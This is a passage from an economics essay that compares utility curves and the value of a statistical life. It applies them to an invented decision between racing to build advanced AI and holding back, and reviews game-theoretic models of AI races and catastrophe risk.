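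Unlike the other curves, Pareto utility predicts that the income elasticity of the VSL rises with income, from 1.09 at $800 a year to 1.83 at $40,000. So far this prediction looks wrong. The OECD reviews several studies that suggest the reverse, including one that finds an elasticity of about 1 in lower-income countries and 0.55 in richer ones. Pareto utility also predicts that risk aversion over money rises with wealth, and Kaplow found only mixed evidence on that. If careful studies over time found elasticities near 2 in rich countries, as the American wage data from 1940 to 1980 suggest, they would support Pareto utility and weaken the case for log utility.

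Treating death as zero consumption is a choice, and a modeller could place death lower or higher on the utility scale and adjust λ to keep the same value of a statistical life (VSL).

### Separating gambles from smoothing over time

Plain CRRA uses a single γ for aversion to gambles and aversion to uneven consumption from year to year, but the two may differ in strength. Elminejad and colleagues point out that their corrected γ of 1 for gambles doesn't justify log utility, because other evidence on consumption smoothing corresponds to a γ of about 3. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* also finds that the two differ, but its γ is higher for gambles.

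Under Epstein–Zin preferences, which Growiec and Prettner recommend, a person values her life by combining this year's consumption with the certainty equivalent of her future, the sure future she would accept in place of the uncertain one. A separate smoothing number determines how she combines the two, and γ affects only the certainty equivalent. Juan Carlos Córdoba and Marla Ripoll have applied similar preferences to the value of life.

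Suppose that death has a value of zero and that the future is worth V if she survives. With a probability r of dying, the certainty equivalent is

(1 − r)^(1/(1−γ)) × V.

A 10 percent risk of death cuts the value of a person's future by 19 percent when γ is 0.5, and by 65 percent when γ is 0.9. At γ = 1 or more, any risk of death is as bad as certain death, so the loss is infinite again. The model can therefore use γ values like those from lottery experiments, but not the values of 2 to 7 from finance.

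In the standard form, doubling consumption in every year doubles V, whatever the smoothing γ. The VSL then rises in proportion to income, which gives the elasticity of 1 that the OECD recommends. Matching Jones's VSL requires a γ of about 0.83. These preferences can therefore fit the VSL, its income elasticity and the evidence on smoothing together, which plain CRRA can't. If further work keeps finding both an elasticity of 1 and a smoothing γ near 3, that would be a strong reason to prefer these preferences to plain CRRA.

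They wouldn't make the planner more cautious, because they don't cap the value of wealth. The break-even risk for a race that permanently multiplies consumption by ten is 32 percent, the same as on the CRRA curve with γ = 0.83, and it approaches 100 percent as the consumption gain grows.

The economist Antoine Bommier has developed another approach for choices about length of life. It scores a life as 1 − e^(−kU), where U is the person's total utility over her life, counting death now as zero, and a higher k means more aversion to losing years. Death now scores 0 and an endless good life scores 1, so both ends are finite, and extra years add less and less.

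The exponential curve differs sharply from Bostrom's power curve over life-years when the gain in years is very large. Suppose a person would accept at most a 10 percent chance of immediate death to double her remaining 40 years. On Bostrom's curve, she should accept up to 42 percent for 1,400 years. On the exponential curve, k is about 2.2 if U is 1 for 40 years, and she should accept at most 11 percent, no matter how many years are on offer.

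A survey could test this by asking people how much risk they would take to double their remaining years, and how much to multiply them by ten. The answer would rise only from 10 percent to 11 percent on the exponential curve, but would reach about 30 percent on the power curve. The test would be weaker for 1,400 years, since people who have never met anyone older than about a hundred can't easily say what such a life would be worth.

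## One racing decision under each placement

Several curves fit the evidence on γ about equally well, and almost none of that evidence covers subjugation. The example below shows how much this matters by applying each way of scoring the losing outcomes to one invented decision.

A state can race to build advanced AI or join an agreement to hold back. Racing has a 70 percent chance of raising everyone's consumption to 100 times today's level, a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and a 10 percent chance that a rival wins anyway and subjugates the population. Restraint has an 85 percent chance of providing an agreed share worth ten times today's consumption, and a 15 percent chance that a rival breaks the agreement and subjugates everyone else. Racing therefore raises the risk of extinction by 20 percentage points and lowers the risk of subjugation by 5.

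### The value of subjugation at which the answer changes

Use Jones's curves, with death at 0 and today's life at 6, and score extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Let x be the utility of a subjugated life. Then

racing = 0.7 × u(100) + 0.1x

restraint = 0.85 × u(10) + 0.15x

and racing is better whenever 0.05x is less than 0.7 × u(100) − 0.85 × u(10).

| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
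| Utility of 100 times today's consumption | 10.61 | 6.99 | 6.50 |
| Utility of 10 times today's consumption | 8.30 | 6.90 | 6.495 |
| Racing, leaving out subjugation | 7.42 | 4.89 | 4.55 |
| Restraint, leaving out subjugation | 7.06 | 5.87 | 5.52 |
| Racing is better if x is below | 7.3 | −19.4 | −19.4 |
| Yearly consumption with that utility | $151,000 | $1,500 | $5,600 |

With log utility, racing is better for every x below 7.3. Life today has a utility of 6, so racing is better for anyone who thinks subjugation is worse than life today. The planner races mainly because going from ten times to 100 times today's consumption adds another 2.3 units of utility, and fear of the rival plays little part in the decision.

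At γ = 2 that step adds only 0.09, and at γ = 3 it adds 0.005, so racing mostly moves probability between outcomes. Compared with restraint, it moves 15 percentage points from good outcomes and 5 from subjugation to extinction. Losing the good outcomes lowers expected utility by about 0.15 × 6.5, or 0.97. For racing to break even, the 5-point drop in subjugation must make up for that loss, so subjugation must lie about three times as far below death as the agreed share lies above it.

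### The verdicts

In the next table, racing's chance of subjugation stays at 10 percent, and any extra extinction risk comes out of the chance of winning. Each percentage is the highest extinction risk at which racing is as good as restraint. The actual risk is 20 percent, so the planner races when the percentage is above 20.

| How the planner scores the losing outcomes | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
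|---|---|---|---|
| Both infinitely bad | Hold back (5%) | Hold back (5%) | Hold back (5%) |
| Only extinction infinitely bad | Hold back (0%) | Hold back (0%) | Hold back (0%) |
| Only subjugation infinitely bad | Race (any risk) | Race (any risk) | Race (any risk) |
| Subjugation as good as life today | Race (21%) | Hold back (1.8%) | Hold back (0.4%) |
| Subjugation as a tenth of today's consumption | Race (22%) | Hold back (8.2%) | Race (39%) |
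| Subjugation equal to death | Race (23%) | Hold back (6.1%) | Hold back (5.1%) |
| Subjugation as far below death as today is above it | Race (26%) | Hold back (10%) | Hold back (9.7%) |
| Floor at $800 a year, subjugation as a tenth of today's consumption | Race (27%) | Hold back (1.2%) | Hold back (0.2%) |

If both losses are infinitely bad, picking the option with the lower total chance of losing means choosing restraint, at 15 percent, over racing, at 30 percent. The choice would switch to racing if the chance of subjugation under restraint rose above 30 percent.

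A steep curve comes close to this rule without any infinities. If subjugation is equal to death, the planner switches to racing once restraint's own risk passes 29 percent at γ = 2 and 29.9 percent at γ = 3, compared with 10.6 percent under log utility. At the two higher values of γ, the prizes are worth almost the same, so the choice depends almost entirely on the chance of surviving.

### Why more risk aversion can favour racing

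In the row where subjugated people live on a tenth of today's consumption, the planner races at γ = 1, holds back at γ = 2 and races again at γ = 3. A higher γ puts more weight on the worst outcome, which changes from extinction to subjugation as γ rises. At γ = 1 (log utility), a subjugated life on $4,000 a year scores 3.7, so extinction is the worst outcome, but the larger prize from racing outweighs that risk. At γ = 2 the subjugated life scores −3, which is slightly worse than death, but not by enough to justify racing's 20 points of extinction risk. At γ = 3 it scores −43.5, so the planner races because holding back makes subjugation more likely.

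The γ = 3 planner's preferences are badly wrong, though. Restraint has an expected utility of 5.52 − 0.15 × 43.5, or about −1, while certain extinction scores 0. This planner would therefore prefer certain extinction to an agreement with an 85 percent chance of making everyone ten times richer. The cause is the curve's neutral consumption level of $11,100 a year, which already produced absurd results for the world's poor. With a floor at $800, the tolerated extinction risk at γ = 3 falls from 39 percent to 0.2 percent. On the Pareto curve, which stays finite at zero consumption, the tolerated risk is 4.8 percent. The planner chooses restraint in both cases.

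The reversal could be justified, because someone could have better reasons than low consumption for putting subjugation far below death. On the health economists' scale, where today's life is 1 and death is 0, subjugation's value x would have to be below about −3.2. In a time trade-off, that means needing more than seven and a half years of good life to make up for less than two and a half years of subjugation. Some respondents give answers like that about severe illness. A cautious planner who held that view of subjugation would race.

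### How firm the log verdict is

Log utility favours racing in every row with finite scores, but usually by a small margin. If subjugation is equal to death, the planner switches to holding back once γ passes about 1.08 or the value of a statistical life (VSL) passes about $13.5 million. If subjugation instead means a tenth of today's consumption, the VSL threshold is about $11 million. Jones uses $10 million, and VSL estimates aren't precise enough to distinguish $10 million from $11 million.

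The score for extinction matters just as much. With subjugation at a tenth of today's consumption, the log planner holds back once extinction is 15 percent worse than the sum of individual deaths. If subjugation is as bad as death, extinction has to be 31 percent worse. A planner who gives even modest weight to later generations would judge extinction bad enough to meet both thresholds. The γ = 3 planner also stops racing once extinction is about twice as bad as the deaths alone.

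If γ is below 1, the planner prefers racing by a larger margin. At γ = 0.83, the value that fits an income elasticity of 1 for the VSL, the planner tolerates a 32 percent extinction risk when subjugation has the same utility as death, and extinction would have to be 2.3 times as bad as the deaths to change the decision.

### Losing control as the worst outcome

The hypothetical decision takes the rival's behaviour as given. In a race, each side's best choice also depends on what the other side does. Published models also differ in how they score the bad outcomes.

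Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival whose AI is safe is worth 1 − W, where W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C. Earlier models capped the harm from a disaster, but here C can exceed 1, so the harm from losing control can outweigh the gain from winning.

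A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control, while a state that pauses and wins has no such risk. The paper bases the 15 percent figure on surveys of AI researchers. Even if both states pause, one eventually wins, so a moratorium in this model amounts to slow and careful development.

If two equally capable states both pause, with W = 1 and little uncertainty about what it takes to build the technology, each wins half the time. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins 82 percent of the time but faces the 15 percent risk. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), against 0.5 from pausing, so pausing is better once C is above about 1.6. If the rival is racing, a state that pauses wins only 18 percent of the time, and pausing is better only when C is above about 8.9.

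Below 1.6, both states race. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause and races if it doesn't. Roussel and colleagues call these three cases Preemption, Safe Harmony and Trust, respectively.

A fourth case, called Subversion, requires one state to be clearly ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both played the same way. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does if C is above about 1.4, but the laggard still races if C is below about 3.6, so between those values the leader pauses while the laggard races.

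A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. With W at 0.7, the two thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who doubt that winning the race would allow complete domination of the losers, would presumably choose a lower W.

These thresholds depend only on the ratio W / (1 + C), the "enmity" in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. For equal states, a mutual pause is stable when enmity is below 0.39, and each state pauses whatever the other does when it is below 0.10. If defeat leaves a tenth of today's consumption, the enmities worked out earlier for a tenfold prize on Jones's curves are all above 0.39, so both states race. If defeat leaves half, they are all between 0.10 and 0.39, so a mutual pause is stable as long as the states trust each other.

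Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the AI safety summits and the new safety institutes. This evidence is weaker than the model. A poll in which 43 percent of people are at least somewhat concerned that AI will cause human extinction mostly measures how likely they think extinction is. C measures how bad they think it would be compared with losing to a rival, which nobody asked them. The paper's companion essay, *The Selfish Moratorium*, accepts that the major powers still seem to think the benefits of racing outweigh the disadvantages.

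### The most reckless competitor

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) scores a catastrophe at −1, losing but surviving at 0, and winning at π. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser limits make the technology stronger in the contest but more likely to cause a catastrophe, and the loosest limits anyone chooses determine the risk for everyone.

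If your limits are tighter than your rival's, you can loosen them to match without adding any risk, because your rival's limits already determine the risk. Doing so raises your chance of winning, so in equilibrium every player chooses the same limits. The player with the highest π has the most reason to loosen them further, so this player's preferences alone determine how much risk everyone runs.

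In the paper's two-player example, π = 0.1 and risk grows in proportion to looseness. The equilibrium risk of catastrophe also depends on α, which measures how much a stronger technology helps. At α = 3, a player whose technology is 10 percent stronger wins 57 percent of the time, and the risk is about 7 percent. At α = 30, the same player wins 95 percent of the time, and the risk is about 42 percent. Competition leads both players to run these risks, even though each would refuse any gamble in which the chance of catastrophe was more than a tenth of the chance of winning.

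Jones's curves supply a π for any pair of outcomes. Let winning multiply consumption by 100, and let the loser stay at today's level:

| Curve | π | Risk of catastrophe, α = 3 | Risk of catastrophe, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (log utility) | 0.77 | 29% | 81% |
| γ = 2 | 0.17 | 10% | 53% |
| γ = 3 | 0.08 | 6% | 38% |

If α is 3 and a state with γ = 3 faces a log-utility rival, the risk is 29 percent rather than 6 percent, and the γ = 3 state can't lower it by being cautious.

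Polborn also finds that two competitors are the worst case, provided π is no higher than 1. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that five teams run more risk than two. The results differ because in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins, which becomes less likely as more teams enter. In Polborn's model, a player who goes beyond everyone else's limits endangers all players, including itself, whether or not it wins, and it gains less by doing so when there are more competitors. Which model better fits an AI race depends on whether a losing project's AI could still cause a catastrophe.

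Setting catastrophe at −1 and defeat at 0 requires every player to prefer defeat to extinction, so the scale can't represent someone who considers subjugation worse than death.

The paper's historical example concerns the same ranking. In 1942 Manhattan Project physicists worried that an atomic explosion might set off a reaction in the air or the oceans and end life on Earth. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled his first response as "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of that, which corresponds to a π of zero. He later settled on a limit of about three in a million, and work continued when the calculated risk was slightly lower.

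If the bomb lowered the chance of a Nazi victory by, say, one percentage point, the limit of three in a million implies that extinction is about 3,300 times as bad as a Nazi victory. Polborn regards the calculated figure as fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model, and suggests that 1 percent would have been more realistic. At that risk, with the same one-point reduction, the bomb would have been worth building only if a Nazi victory was at least as bad as the end of life on Earth.

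### A loser who shares in the growth

Both models start from abstract payoffs. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft student thesis, instead puts Jones's consumption curves into a race. Each unit of AI use brings the same 10 percent growth and 1 percent extinction risk as a year of AI use in Jones's simplest model. Two teams choose how much AI to use, and one starts ahead. The winner gets the full consumption and the loser gets a fixed share, which Currie sets at around 70 percent, partly because Japan's income per person had reached 77 percent of the American level by 1980, a generation after its defeat in the Second World War.

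The leader has to use enough AI that the follower would rather lose than take the extra risk of overtaking. With log utility and a modest lead, humanity has a 25 percent chance of surviving, compared with 67 percent under Jones's single planner. At γ = 2, Currie's formula gives 88 percent.

An algebra error in the draft makes the race look safer than it is. The calculation of the follower's decision to overtake includes the added risk but omits the added consumption. Including it lowers survival to 9 percent with log utility and 85 percent at γ = 2. The main conclusion still holds, and the gap between the race and the planner is wider than the draft reports.

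More risk aversion makes the race safer in this model, but in the model by Armstrong and colleagues it raised enmity and made the race more dangerous, because the loser was stuck at a tenth of today's consumption and a higher γ made that look terrible. In this model the loser's consumption grows along with the winner's, so after enough growth even a small share is a comfortable life that isn't worth risking. If the loser keeps only a tenth of the winner's consumption, corrected survival is about 65 percent at γ = 2 and 74 percent at γ = 3. With log utility, survival is about two in a million, because a tenfold difference in consumption is worth as much to the rich as to the poor.

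The 70 percent share is the least secure part of the thesis, because losers of a war who recover to 77 percent of the winner's income are a poor guide to total subjugation. The share fits a race between countries that expect to keep trading with each other afterwards.

### When the score for extinction drops out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to a race already under way. Let s be the chance that the AI is safe, V the prize, S the follower's share of it, D the cost of ruin and I the cost of deployment. The leader expects (1 − S)sV − (1 − s)D − I, and the follower expects SsV − (1 − s)D. The ruin term is the same in both, so deploying first is better whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)s), however large D is. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and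 it widens as D rises.

That seems to contradict *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, which finds that the badness of doom can make a mutual pause stable. In the post, neither side wants to break the pause once the risk of doom is above the ordinary break-even risk, with the present as the safe option. That threshold is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. With a prize of 100 times today's consumption, the threshold under Jones's curves is 43 percent for log utility, 14 percent at γ = 2 and 7.7 percent at γ = 3. The utility of losing to the rival doesn't affect the threshold.

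The two arguments compare racing with different alternatives. In the post, nothing happens if neither side builds the AI, so a side that breaks the pause creates the risk of doom. In Tan's argument, the rival will deploy if you don't, and the risk is the same whoever deploys. If the invented decision is changed to match Tan's argument, restraint also carries a 20 percent chance of extinction and otherwise ends in subjugation. Racing is then better for anyone who would rather win than be subjugated, whatever score extinction gets. The post reaches the same result for a player whose rival is certain to build.

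The cancellation is exact only if both sides' AIs are equally safe. If you believe yours is safer, Tan adds a "saviour premium" equal to D times the difference in the chance of success, so a worse catastrophe gives you more reason to hurry.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that competition need not lead this far. It sets every payoff to zero after a disaster, following Jones and the literature on the value of life, while a firm that has fallen behind still earns something. If firms can see at once when a rival stops, both stop by the time the percentage gain in profit from continuing no longer exceeds the risk of disaster. Jones's rule for when to stop using AI has the same form, with utility in place of profit. If firms learn of a rival's decision only after a long delay, both can rationally race until disaster is certain, because a firm that stops alone gives up profit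 without ending the danger.

At the other extreme, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each country a security score equal to its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Because losing to the rival lowers that score and extinction isn't part of it, every country gives up safety for speed. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race can create conditions for cooperation.

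### What holds under every placement

Neither option in the invented decision is better in every row of the table, but changing the odds can settle the choice where changing the scores can't. Suppose better verification lowers the chance of subjugation under restraint from 15 to 10 percent, the same as under racing. Then x cancels, and restraint is better on all three of Jones's curves, though with log utility only by 7.47 to 7.42. If the chance falls below 10 percent, restraint stays better for any x below the value of the agreed share, whether subjugation is mild poverty, as bad as death or infinitely bad. This result fails only on curves that value the larger prize more highly than those three do. With log utility and an $800 floor, for example, the chance of subjugation under restraint would have to be about 2 percent or less for restraint to be better, and at γ = 0.83 the planner would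 race even if restraint were perfectly safe.

Treating the loser better also reduces the pressure to race in most of the published models, whatever their scale. It lowers W in Roussel and colleagues' model, lowers π in Polborn's and raises the loser's share in Currie's. In Tan's formula, no prize is large enough to justify deploying first once the follower's share reaches one half. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that two countries are locked into racing when the gap between the first and second prizes, multiplied by the extra chance of coming first, exceeds the shared cost of going faster. Narrowing the gap makes this condition harder to meet, even if the countries disagree about how bad the catastrophe would be. It doesn't guarantee a pause, because even when the cost is larger than that product, racing together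 is as stable as holding back together, and each country has to be confident that the other will hold back.
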